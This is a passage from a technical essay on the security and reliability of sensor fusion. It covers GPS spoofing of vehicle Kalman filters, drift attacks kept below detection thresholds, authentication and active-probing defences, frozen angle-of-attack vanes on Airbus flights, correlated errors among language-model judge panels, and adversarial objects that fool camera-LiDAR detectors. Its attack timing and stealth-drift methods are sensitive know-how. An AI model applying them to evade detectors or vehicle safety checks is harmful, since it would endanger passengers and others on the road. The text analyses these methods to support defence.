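Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the car's motion and the take-over effect. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues dispute this (*The Ghost Navigator*, 2025). In a vehicle's filter, the matrix that carries the state forward contains the acceleration, so the predicted variance changes when the car speeds up or turns. To separate this effect from sensor noise, they generated noise-free data for many kinds of motion, and found that acceleration and fast cruising both make the filter easier to mislead. An attack timed to the car's motion succeeded in 82% of attempts to force the car off the road, against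 59.5% for FusionRipper in the same tests. For attempts to force it into the oncoming lane, the figures were 73.5% and 45.5%. They also report tests on a real vehicle.

FusionRipper's rates in these tests are far below those in the original study, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the drives and the settings. The more important change is that an attacker no longer needs to know the filter's variance, which nobody outside the car can read, and can instead watch for the car to accelerate.

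### Testing the whole history

A test that adds up scores slows the drift but does not stop it. It easily catches the crude drift in the first table. Three scores of 2.78 make 8.33, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 7.81 for a sum of three, so the alarm sounds when the error is 6.7 metres. But suppose an attacker shifts each innovation by only half a metre and leaves the natural noise in place. The chance that a sum of 30 scores exceeds its threshold then rises from 5% to only about 6%, while the estimate still moves by 0.22 metres a step, or 22 metres in a hundred steps.

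The test becomes much stronger if the attacker cannot predict what the reference will show. *An INS Monitor to Detect GNSS Spoofers Capable of Tracking Vehicle Position* (Tanıl, Khanafseh and colleagues, 2017) studies an aircraft that combines satellite positions with an inertial unit, which no radio signal can influence. The monitor adds up the scores over time. Gusts push the aircraft off its planned path, and the autopilot manoeuvres in response to the false position. The inertial unit senses these movements at once, but a false satellite signal does not reflect them unless the attacker measures the aircraft's position and copies it into the signal. Even then, any error or delay in the tracking shows up in the innovations.

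For a Boeing 747 on final approach, their calculations show that the monitor detects spoofing reliably unless the attacker tracks the aircraft almost perfectly and without delay. Their earlier work shows that an attacker who knew the exact flight path could add errors slowly enough to exceed the safety limits without triggering an alarm. On the ground, potholes and sudden braking make a vehicle's motion unpredictable, as gusts do for an aircraft. GPS World describes a detector for road vehicles that relies on antenna movements of less than a centimetre, which are too small for a spoofer to predict.

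Apollo's filter also had an inertial unit, but it used the unit for prediction and tested readings one at a time. The longer test needs a good inertial unit and accurate variances. Quartararo and Langel found that small errors in the variances distort long sums. After an alarm, the filter also needs an uncorrupted source to restart from, such as the backup trajectory the NASA handbook recommends.

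On a car, a camera can provide another check. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, a later paper by some of the FusionRipper researchers, proposes using the painted lane lines to detect the sideways drift and correct it. The check has to allow for intended lane changes and worn paint, and an attacker can fool a camera too.

### Occasional readings that nobody can forge

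A sensor can protect each reading with a message authentication code, a short string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can compute. An attacker on the network cannot alter the reading unnoticed. But the codes take up space, and the standard network in cars carries only 64 bits of data per message. Jovanov and Pajic give an example in which two sensors can both send their readings on time without codes, but not with a code on every message.

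They prove that occasional authentication codes are enough to keep the error bounded, even if the attacker controls every sensor at all other times and knows exactly when the authenticated readings are due. At an authenticated step the attacker can add nothing to the readings, so a is zero and the innovation changes by −H·A·d. If the estimate is far from the truth, the genuine reading will fail the test. With an error of 44 metres, it would score more than 200. The attacker therefore has to bring the estimate back close to the truth before each authenticated step.

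The number of consecutive authenticated steps required depends on the system, but it is never more than the number of steps the sensors need to determine the whole state. One step is therefore enough if the sensors measure both position and speed. One step is also enough for any system if the attacker does not know the schedule. The interval between authenticated steps can be any length, as long as it has an upper limit.

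A bound can still be too large to be useful. Ignoring noise, suppose the attacker in the parked-car example keeps every innovation within 5 metres. If one reading in twenty is authentic, he can push the estimate 25 metres off over ten steps, then bring it back over nine so that the authentic reading arrives when the error is 5 metres and passes the test. With one authentic reading in five, the peak error is about 7 metres.

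Jovanov and Pajic therefore also show how to calculate the worst error under a given schedule. In their simulated vehicle, which took a reading every hundredth of a second, the limit was about half a metre for the position error and half a metre per second for the speed error. Without authentication, an attacker controlling all the sensors could push the error past the limit in four steps. Authenticating every thirtieth step, less than 3.4% of the messages, kept the error within the limit, but authenticating every thirty-fifth step was not enough.

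These theorems cover Kalman filters with a fixed gain. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) shows that with some other estimators, the error can grow without limit even when the system is stable, so the first row of the table for different values of A does not apply to them. With some types of detector, one authentication in every bounded interval again keeps the error bounded.

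An authentication code, like a signature, proves only who sent a reading. Codes on the car's network would not have stopped FusionRipper, because it deceives the satellite receiver itself. The satellites would have to authenticate their own signals. Shen and colleagues note that this requires large changes to satellites and receivers, and that an attacker could still record genuine signals and replay them.

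### Moving on purpose

A system can also act to test its sensors. If a drone adds a small movement to its planned path, genuine sensors will register it, but a sensor fed by an attacker's simulation may not. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) develops this idea for systems where several sensors may be corrupted at once.

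Their method needs some sensors that the designer trusts. The computer uses these sensors and fixed limits on the noise to calculate the set of states the drone could be in, and then the set of readings each suspect sensor could give if it were uncorrupted. A reading outside that second set proves that the sensor is corrupted. If the false readings stay inside it, the computer adds control inputs chosen to separate uncorrupted readings from those the attacker would produce.

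In a simulation, an attacker corrupted a drone's satellite receiver and LiDAR and pulled the drone off course without setting off a chi-squared detector. Once the method began adding extra control inputs, it revealed the attack on the satellite receiver in 0.7 seconds and on the LiDAR in 1.4. With a weaker attack, it took 1.7 and 4.6 seconds, because smaller deviations take longer to separate from the noise. The extra inputs make the flight less steady. They could be accelerations of up to 2 metres per second squared, about a fifth of gravity, which a drone in open air may tolerate better than a vehicle full of passengers.

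The method also depends on how the attacker forges his readings. *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) proves that no extra control input can help a Kalman filter with a chi-squared detector find an attacker who adds offsets to genuine readings. The genuine part of each reading reflects the movement caused by the extra input. The filter also receives that input and includes the movement in its prediction, so the movement cancels out of the innovation and only the offset remains. Tian and colleagues assume an attacker who generates readings from his own model of the drone, which lacks the extra input. They also have trusted sensors to compare against, which the proof by Miao and colleagues does not include.

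Miao and colleagues instead propose defending against offsets with a secret code. The sensors multiply their readings by a secret matrix before sending them, and the filter multiplies what it receives by the inverse. This recovers genuine readings exactly but changes any offset the attacker added in transit, so the offset no longer keeps the innovations small. The code adds no bits to the messages. It fails if the attacker corrupts the sensor before the coding step. An attacker who watches for long enough can also work out the matrix, so the system has to keep changing it.

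### An attacker or an ageing sensor

Many slow drifts have innocent causes. Suppose a car's satellite position and its LiDAR position agree on Monday and then move apart by 2 centimetres a day. The satellite receiver may be ageing, somebody may be spoofing it, or the LiDAR's stored map may be out of date. If the readings are the same in all three cases, no rule that uses only the readings can tell them apart. But the owner should recalibrate the receiver in the first case, reject it in the second and replace the map in the third.

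Designers also want filters to adapt to real changes. The filters used by Tanıl and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues estimate and correct for the bias of the inertial sensors, which is the constant or slowly changing part of their error. A false position that drifts slowly enough can look like a change in that bias. The filter may then wrongly correct an uncorrupted inertial sensor until it agrees with the false position. A filter that never adjusted its bias estimate would resist this attack, but it would become less accurate as its sensors aged.

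*Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which an attacker knows the model and can alter every control input and sensor reading. The attacker moves the vehicle 10 metres to the left, calculates the effect on the sensors and subtracts it from their readings. In a linear system, the readings then have the same probability distribution as in normal operation. No test based only on the readings can detect this attack, however long it runs.

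Weaker attackers may leave traces that ageing does not. An ageing sensor drifts at a rate that doesn't depend on the filter's state, while FusionRipper speeds up when the filter's variance is high. A drift that accelerates just when the car is most vulnerable is therefore suspicious. But a patient attacker can avoid this pattern by imitating ageing.

Telling the cases apart then requires information from outside the readings, such as a laboratory calibration, a fresh survey of the road or a message with a valid code. Griffioen and colleagues observe that every defence they review relies on a component the attacker cannot reach and on periods when the system can trust its information. They also give a method for conservatively estimating how long a system can remain under a stealthy attack before it becomes unsafe, so that the designer can schedule the trusted periods. For the parked car,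 one trusted reading in five is enough if an error of 10 metres is acceptable. If the limit is 2 metres, no such schedule works, because a single false reading can move the estimate by 2.2 metres.

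## Shared causes and the corrupted majority

FusionRipper corrupts one source so that the filter's own test rejects the others. A vote will also reject the correct sources if a single cause, which can be as simple as cold weather and a little water, corrupts most of the sources.

### Two vanes frozen at the same angle

Airbus A320-family airliners have three small vanes that turn with the airflow to measure the angle of attack, the same quantity for which the computers on Qantas Flight 72 acted on false readings. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an A320, crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, an information sheet from the French air accident bureau (BEA), describes the flight as a check before the aircraft's return to its owner. Two of the three vanes stuck during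 cruise and did not move again before the crash.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, explain that water got into the casings of two sensors and froze at altitude. Albright (2016), in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*, reproduces the findings of the bureau's final report, which put the frozen vanes at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. Both angles were normal for cruise, so the readings became wrong only when the aircraft slowed down. The monitoring system gave no warning because the two vanes had stopped at almost the same time and angle.

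The crew wanted to demonstrate the aircraft's stall protection. They let the speed fall at about 3,000 feet and waited for the protection to act, but it relied on the frozen vanes and never did. The stall warning then sounded at about the right angle, which showed that the third vane was working. The pilots applied full thrust, but the automatic trim had already moved the stabiliser fully nose-up, and they lost control. The bureau also blamed the crew's decision to improvise the check at low altitude.

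Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao on 5 November 2014. *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigators, the BFU, describes the flight minute by minute. Vanes 1 and 2 froze during the climb, and the angles computed from them stayed at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees. The protection's threshold falls as an aircraft speeds up, and by Mach 0.675 it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, slightly below the angle the computers were using. As soon as the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute before the captain levelled it by pulling his sidestick fully back, and he then had to keep pulling for most of an hour.

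The A321's computers compare each sensor with the mean of all three, and use only sensors 1 and 2 as long as neither has failed this test. If the two frozen vanes both give 4.5 degrees and the working one gives 1.5, the mean is 3.5, so the working sensor is 2 degrees away from it and each frozen one only 1 degree. When two sensors agree, the third is always twice as far from the mean as they are, so it fails first. On Flight 1829 the computers rejected sensor 3, the correct one, about a minute after the dive began.

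The fault display also pointed to sensor 3, and the crew switched off its data unit first, which changed nothing. Technicians on the ground looked at all three values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew switched off unit 2, the flight controls changed to a mode without the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again.

The common-quantity assumption held on both flights, since all three vanes measured the same airflow, and sensor 3 stayed within its error bound. The fault bound failed because the sensors did not fail independently. Two of the three were wrong, and a vote among three can tolerate only one faulty sensor (the 2f + 1 threshold). The median of the three angles would have been right on Qantas Flight 72, but on these two flights it would have come from a frozen vane.

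Airbus responded to the Lufthansa incident with an emergency procedure in which crews switch off two of the three data units. In separate directives, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, required airlines to replace certain sensors and to install flight-computer software that better detects blocked sensors, including several blocked at once. It is not certain why the Lufthansa vanes froze together. The German investigators examined all three at the manufacturer and found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain it.

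### Programs written by separate teams

A designer might try to remove physical causes such as rinse water by keeping the sources apart. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and a voter takes the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

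Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently at the same rates. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

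In a later analysis of the faults, published in 1990, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found two reasons why versions failed on the same inputs. Some programmers had made logically equivalent mistakes in the hardest parts of the problem. Other versions used different algorithms and had unrelated faults, but those faults still caused failures on the same inputs. Keeping the programmers apart could not remove either cause, because they were all solving the same problem.

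Knight and Leveson calculated from the experiment's data that a voting system of three versions chosen at random would still fail about 19 times less often than a single version. With independent failures, the improvement would have been several hundredfold. Hatton (1997), in *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version*, used the 19-fold improvement to argue that three versions can be the better investment, since it is hard to make one program many times more reliable. A designer can therefore expect voting to help, but cannot calculate how much by multiplying failure rates. A safety case that claims one failure in a billion hours usually depends on that multiplication.

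### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation between errors into a number of independent sources. Suppose N sources have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their average is then one source's variance multiplied by (1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For independent sources the factor is 1/N. The correlated sources are therefore worth

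N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. Nine sources with r = 0.4 give 9/4.2, or about 2.1 effective votes. As N grows, the number approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.4 no number of sources is worth more than 2.5 independent ones.

| Correlation r | 3 sources | 9 sources | 21 sources | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 21 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

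When each answer is either right or wrong, an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, and r is the correlation between two sources' scores. If each source errs 30% of the time and r is 0.4, a source errs 58% of the time on questions that another source gets wrong.

Effective votes measure the precision of an average. They do not determine how many corrupted sources a system can tolerate, or even how accurate a majority vote is. Zhang (2026) points out in *Unanimously Bullish* that the accuracy of a three-member majority also depends on how often all three members are right together, which the pairwise correlations do not determine.

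### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Developers often have several language models grade an answer and take the majority verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes such a panel is equivalent to. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and the last four judges added only 0.2 of that total.

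The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. Methods that weight the judges more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the estimate for independent judges, even when they had access to the correct answers.

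Kohli deliberately drew a third of the pairs from those on which the human annotators disagreed most. On these pairs, a model can be marked wrong for taking a defensible minority view, which probably inflates the number of shared errors. But the panel also had about two effective votes on a task where its accuracy was 93%.

When two language models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they choose the same wrong option more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and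 13%.

After allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across developers, and on the smaller leaderboard accuracy mattered more than a shared developer. One pair of models from two companies, Google and Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues found no published link between them. Because more accurate models make fewer errors, two strong models may share fewer mistakes in total than two weak ones, even though a larger fraction of their mistakes is shared.

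Newer models behave the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 questions with four options each. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

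The vote scored six points below the best model, partly because it included weak models with scores as low as 0.577. It still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the average, so voting helps a user who does not know which model is best.

Some of the shared errors had an identifiable cause. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document missing from the prompt, or to a court ruling from after the models' training. In others the right option was "both" or "none of the above", and nearly every model preferred a specific answer. Missing information affects all the models at once, much as the rinse water affected two vanes.

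### When the wrong answers scatter

In both the legal benchmark and the case of the frozen vanes, the wrong sources agreed with one another. The monitoring on Flight 888T missed the fault because the two angles were nearly equal. If one vane had stopped at 4 degrees and the other at 12, the computers would at least have had a discrepancy to detect.

A vote can tolerate more errors if the wrong answers differ. Suppose nine sources answer a question with many possible answers, and only four are right. The correct answer wins by four votes to one if the other five all give different answers, but loses five to four if they agree. The requirement that fewer than half the sources be corrupted guards against the worst case, in which all the corrupted sources give the same wrong answer. Random faults rarely produce that case, but an attacker would try to.

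Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, show that as one model is sampled more times, the winner of the vote becomes the model's most common answer to the question. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten wrong answers, the right answer will almost certainly win a vote of thirty samples. If it gives the right answer 40% of the time but one wrong answer 45% of the time, adding samples makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

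The experiments used 13 open models and teams of up to 30. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single sample was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 samples was right 54% of the time. When the models answered directly, voting was barely more accurate than a single sample. On rough numerical estimates, averaging many samples cut the squared error by only about 6%, because about 87% of it came from a bias that all samples of a model shared, like thermometers that all read two degrees high. A team of five small models from different families beat its members on the estimates, but on questions with one right answer, mixed teams did no better than their strongest member.

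In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, a panel of 21 model configurations had only 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Kohli's panel had almost the same number of effective votes but did not outperform its best judge, so that number cannot by itself predict whether a panel will do so.

### Sources that fail for different reasons

A designer can try to remove the shared cause by using sources that work differently. On Flight 888T, one computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the frozen vanes made the first estimate wrong, the two figures differed, and a message to check the weight appeared. According to the findings that Albright reproduces, nobody noticed it. On Flight 1829, the crew confirmed their airspeed by comparing the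 aircraft's pitch and thrust with the values in the handbook.

These checks work because ice in a vane does not affect the fuel gauge. They are also less accurate, since a weight estimate only loosely constrains the angle of attack at a given moment, and they need a sound model to link the two quantities. Sensors of different kinds can also fail from a shared cause, as when one object causes errors in both a camera and a LiDAR.

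For language models, the equivalent is to mix developers, in the hope that their training data differ. This does lower the correlation between judges, which in *SynthAVE* averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, a panel from one family can never be worth more than 1.9 votes, and a panel from different families can never be worth more than 2.9. Manrique and colleagues found that the models' answers clustered by ability and not by developer, with Claude Opus answering more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet.

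A lower correlation may not mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that each judge whether a claim is true. If they wrongly accept a fraction p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, they both accept a false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + r·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

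The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If a model with a 10% error rate is paired with one from another family that has the same error rate and a correlation of 0.26, both are wrong on 3.3% of cases. If it is paired with one from the same family that has a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 2.9%. The more accurate partner is the better choice here, although it is less independent.

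Gorbett and colleagues measured this on 15 open models, using a simple classifier called a probe to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

A check of a different kind may add more than another model. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) describes a panel of seven models that scored candidate solutions. Replacing one of the models with a verification signal improved the panel's accuracy, although the number of effective votes did not measurably change. All the gains came on items where the vote was close, because one vote can change the result only there. An average correlation over all items can fail to reflect such a gain.

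### Listing which sources can fail together

The bound "at most f of n" treats every group of f sources as equally likely to fail. *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures* (Junqueira and Marzullo, 2003) replaces this bound with a list of the groups that can fail together. It defines a core as a smallest group of computers that cannot all fail in the same run, and a survivor set as a smallest group that might be the only computers still working. If any f can fail, the cores are the groups of f + 1 and the survivor sets are the groups of n − f. Agreement under Byzantine faults requires the overlap of any two survivor sets to contain a core. With a plain bound of f, this condition becomes n ≥ 3f + 1.

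A single trusted combiner with exact readings can recover the true value if any two survivor sets share a source. Suppose an aircraft has four angle sensors. Sensors 1 and 2 are vanes of the same type and may freeze together. Sensors 3 and 4 are of two other types, and each can only fail alone. If sensors 1 and 2 show 4.5 degrees and sensors 3 and 4 show 12, knowing only that at most two sensors have failed leaves a tie. The list of possible failures excludes sensors 3 and 4 failing together, so the true angle must be 12. Four sensors are therefore enough to survive this double failure, whereas tolerating any two failures would take five.

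The same method reveals a problem with the A320's three vanes. If vanes 1 and 2 can fail together, the survivor sets are vane 3 alone and vanes 1 and 2 together. These sets have no member in common, so no voting rule can be right in both cases. The designer would learn this before the first flight, but only if someone had listed frozen water as a possible cause of failure.

The method's weakness is that it depends entirely on the list. The manufacturer of the data unit on Qantas Flight 72 had not listed repeated spikes among the unit's possible failures. A designer can reasonably list the power supplies and operating systems that a group of computers shares, but developers seldom publish enough about their training data for anyone to make such a list for language models. To cover the legal questions that all 15 models got wrong, the list would also need an entry in which every source fails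 at once, which would leave no survivor set and make any guarantee impossible.

### Measuring shared error without the right answer

Engineers can estimate independent errors by comparing sources, but they cannot find shared errors this way. If two thermometers read T + c + e₁ and T + c + e₂, where T is the true temperature and c is an error they share, the difference between the readings is e₁ − e₂. The shared error c cancels out, so collecting more data does not reveal it.

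Some shared faults leave other traces. A real angle of attack always varies, so a vane that reports exactly the same value for an hour and a half has almost certainly stuck. After the Lufthansa incident, the German investigators received analyses in which airlines had searched their flight recordings for such constant values, and planned to use them to estimate how often a similar incident might happen. However, the airlines' methods differed, and the investigators did not know them in detail.

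Gorbett and colleagues devised a similar check for language models. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." Exactly one of the two is true, so a model that accepts both has made an error, and we can detect the error without knowing which claim is true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on the rate at which both models accept the same false claim.

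Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both also accept the true claim, so the check shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, when the real rate is 10%. The check misses the other four because at least one model rejects the true claim and so does not contradict itself. Among the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers, up to 37% were false, and the check could certify, without any labels, that at least 11% were false.

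The check becomes weaker as models become more consistent. A model trained to answer consistently about opposite claims will rarely accept both, and its remaining errors will look like correct answers. The lower bound on shared error then falls towards zero, whatever the real rate.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the shared errors among claims that two models accept, using claims with known answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kind of claims it was trained on and between 0.64 and 0.66 on new datasets.

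## Learned perception and the missing error bound

Interval intersection, voting and gating all need an error bound for working sources. A thermometer comes with a tolerance that its manufacturer measured, but a neural network that finds cars in camera images has no such tolerance. Its developers know its average error rate on a set of test images, which doesn't limit its error on the next image.

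The camera can meet its specification while the network mislabels what it records. If somebody puts a sticker on a stop sign, the camera records the sticker accurately, and the error arises only when the network labels the sign. The source being fused is therefore the camera and the network together, and a tolerance for the camera alone does not bound its error.

### Small changes and large errors

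An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Suppose a network computed its score for "car" as a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, with every weight of size 0.01. If an attacker shifts every number by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 5.9. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only 0.015, because most of the shifts cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but over small changes many behave enough like one for the attack to work.

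Ivanov and colleagues used a test drive to set the error bound for their robot's camera. Such a drive would show how a network responds to ordinary variation, but it would not give a reliable bound under attack, because an attacker's changes can have hundreds of times the effect of ordinary noise of the same size.

A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate the best direction in which to change each pixel. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also separates digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical ones, which change the scene, for example with altered road signs or a flashlight.

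### Fusing estimates and fusing features

In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, which produces a final estimate such as "car, 31 metres ahead", and a separate rule combines the estimates. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes the usual rule for objects. The system projects the LiDAR's bounding box onto the camera image and accepts a match if it overlaps the camera's box by more than a set fraction.

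To estimate a distance, the designer can use the median or Marzullo's algorithm, provided that each estimate comes with an interval. Whether an object exists is a yes-or-no question, and two sensors cannot settle it if one may be corrupted. If the car brakes only when both sensors report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by corrupting one of them. If it brakes when either sensor reports one, the attacker can create a false obstacle the same way. A majority vote among three sensors prevents both attacks, in line with the 2f + 1 threshold.

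Most recent systems instead fuse features, the intermediate numbers a network computes. Suppose one layer computes 0.5 × camera + 0.3 × LiDAR + 0.2 × radar. Raising the camera feature by d raises the result by 0.5d, whatever the other two features are, just as one thermometer can move the mean. Many networks rescale their features, which keeps the result bounded, but it can still move from "car" to "no car". Some also compute the weights from the features, so a corrupted feature may increase its own weight. Marzullo's proof relies on counting how many sources agree on a value, which is not possible after this layer because it has combined their separate reports.

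Designers accept this because fusing features is more accurate. A faint shape in the image and a few laser returns may together indicate a pedestrian when neither is enough alone. The best mixture also varies. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Cocoon* that for small, distant objects in daylight, a detector was most confident with the camera and LiDAR weighted 7 to 3, while at night more weight on the LiDAR worked better. Their method scores how unusual each sensor's features are compared with a stored set, and uses the scores to set the weights for each possible object. When the camera malfunctioned, this raised detection accuracy by 15% over fixed weights. But the score does not limit how far a corrupted feature can move the result, and corrupted features that an attacker kept looking ordinary would keep their full weight.

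### Objects that both sensors miss

One argument for combining a camera with a LiDAR is that an object designed to mislead one would not mislead the other, because the camera records colour and texture while the LiDAR records shape. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) cites *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) as an example of a single 3D-printed object designed to mislead both. That attack required full knowledge of the networks.

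*Agent-OBJ* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only the detectors' outputs. A language model edits a text description of a pedestrian, changing details such as clothing or a carried bag, and a generator turns the description into a 3D figure. Software inserts the figure into the camera images and LiDAR scans of recorded driving scenes, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car. A camera-only detector and a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data then process each scene, and the program keeps the edits that make them less confident.

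The experiment covered 50 moments from ten scenes, with four orientations of the figure and 800 detector queries each time. Both detectors missed the finished figure in 64% of trials, compared with 1% for an ordinary generated pedestrian. Figures optimised against one fusion detector also worked unchanged on another, with a joint miss rate of 66.2%. Adding a second fusion network of a different design would therefore have provided little protection.

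The fusion detector missed the figure in 96% of trials and the camera detector in 68%, but the two tests were not equally strict. The fusion detector's test counted a detection only if the detected and true boxes shared more than half of their combined volume. For a person 60 centimetres wide, a box 20 centimetres too far to one side fails, so the detector may have found some of the "missed" pedestrians in slightly the wrong place. The camera detector's test used flat boxes in the image, where errors in distance matter less.

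The paper's comparison with the 2021 attack is unreliable. It reports that the attack succeeds 18.6% of the time against the camera detector and 20.9% of the time against both detectors together. The attack succeeds against both only when the camera detector misses the object, so the second rate cannot be higher than the first.

### Objects that do not exist

Khan and Hasan studied the opposite attack, in which the camera and the LiDAR both report an object that is not there. Their attacker projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects false returns into the LiDAR. The two signals must match in position and arrive within tens of milliseconds of each other.

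They edited 400 recorded scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, instead of building the hardware. They added a false car to 200 scenes and a false pedestrian to the other 200. Each false object was an image patch with a matching cluster of laser points, placed 20 to 40 metres ahead. The detector reported the false object, with the right class and a confidence above 0.5, in 342 scenes (85.5%). The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

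This is weak evidence about fusion. The detector was PointPillars, which the same two researchers describe as a LiDAR algorithm in another paper, by Khan and colleagues. The experiment had no run in which only the laser data changed, so the image patches may have contributed nothing. The false objects also closely imitated real ones, using patterns drawn from other scenes, so a detector that reports them is working normally.

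Few researchers have studied such attacks. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven attacked fusion systems, and one of those was FusionRipper, which targets the car's position rather than its detection of objects. At least three of the seven corrupted a single sensor. Only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues also found that papers often recommend fusion as a defence against single-sensor attacks without testing whether it works.

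### Blurred images and false radar points

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of corrupting each sensor in turn. It tests five published fusion networks, two that detect objects and three that estimate depth, on nuScenes, another public driving dataset. All five combine features rather than only final estimates, including the one the paper classes as late fusion.

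Eight perturbations affected the camera. Three were ordinary blurs, such as dirt on a lens might cause. Four were motion blurs, which an attacker can produce by aiming sound at the camera's stabiliser, and one imitated an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations changed the measured depths by up to 200%, added up to 50% more points, or removed up to 70% of the points. The table shows how each network's accuracy or error changed at the strongest setting, with one motion blur as the camera example.

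| Network | Measure | Vertical motion blur | Radar depths wrong by 200% | 50% false radar points | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | detection accuracy | −25% | −4% | −2% | −3% |
| CRN | detection accuracy | −25% | −8% | −7% | −3% |
| RC-PDA | depth error | +116% to +175% | +21% | +2% | +4% |
| Cam&mmWave | depth error | +412% | +13% | +2% | +3% |
| DORN | depth error | +333% | +17% | +1% | +2% |

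RC-PDA's result under blur is given as a range because the camera tests include two sets of results for it. Even at the lowest setting of the same motion blur, Cam&mmWave's depth error was three and a half times its normal value.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks use radar. An image has a value at every pixel, while radar returns only scattered points. The detection networks commonly propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, so most false points never reach the final stage. They also learn to give uncertain radar points less weight. The depth networks use radar distances more directly, so wrong depths affected them more.

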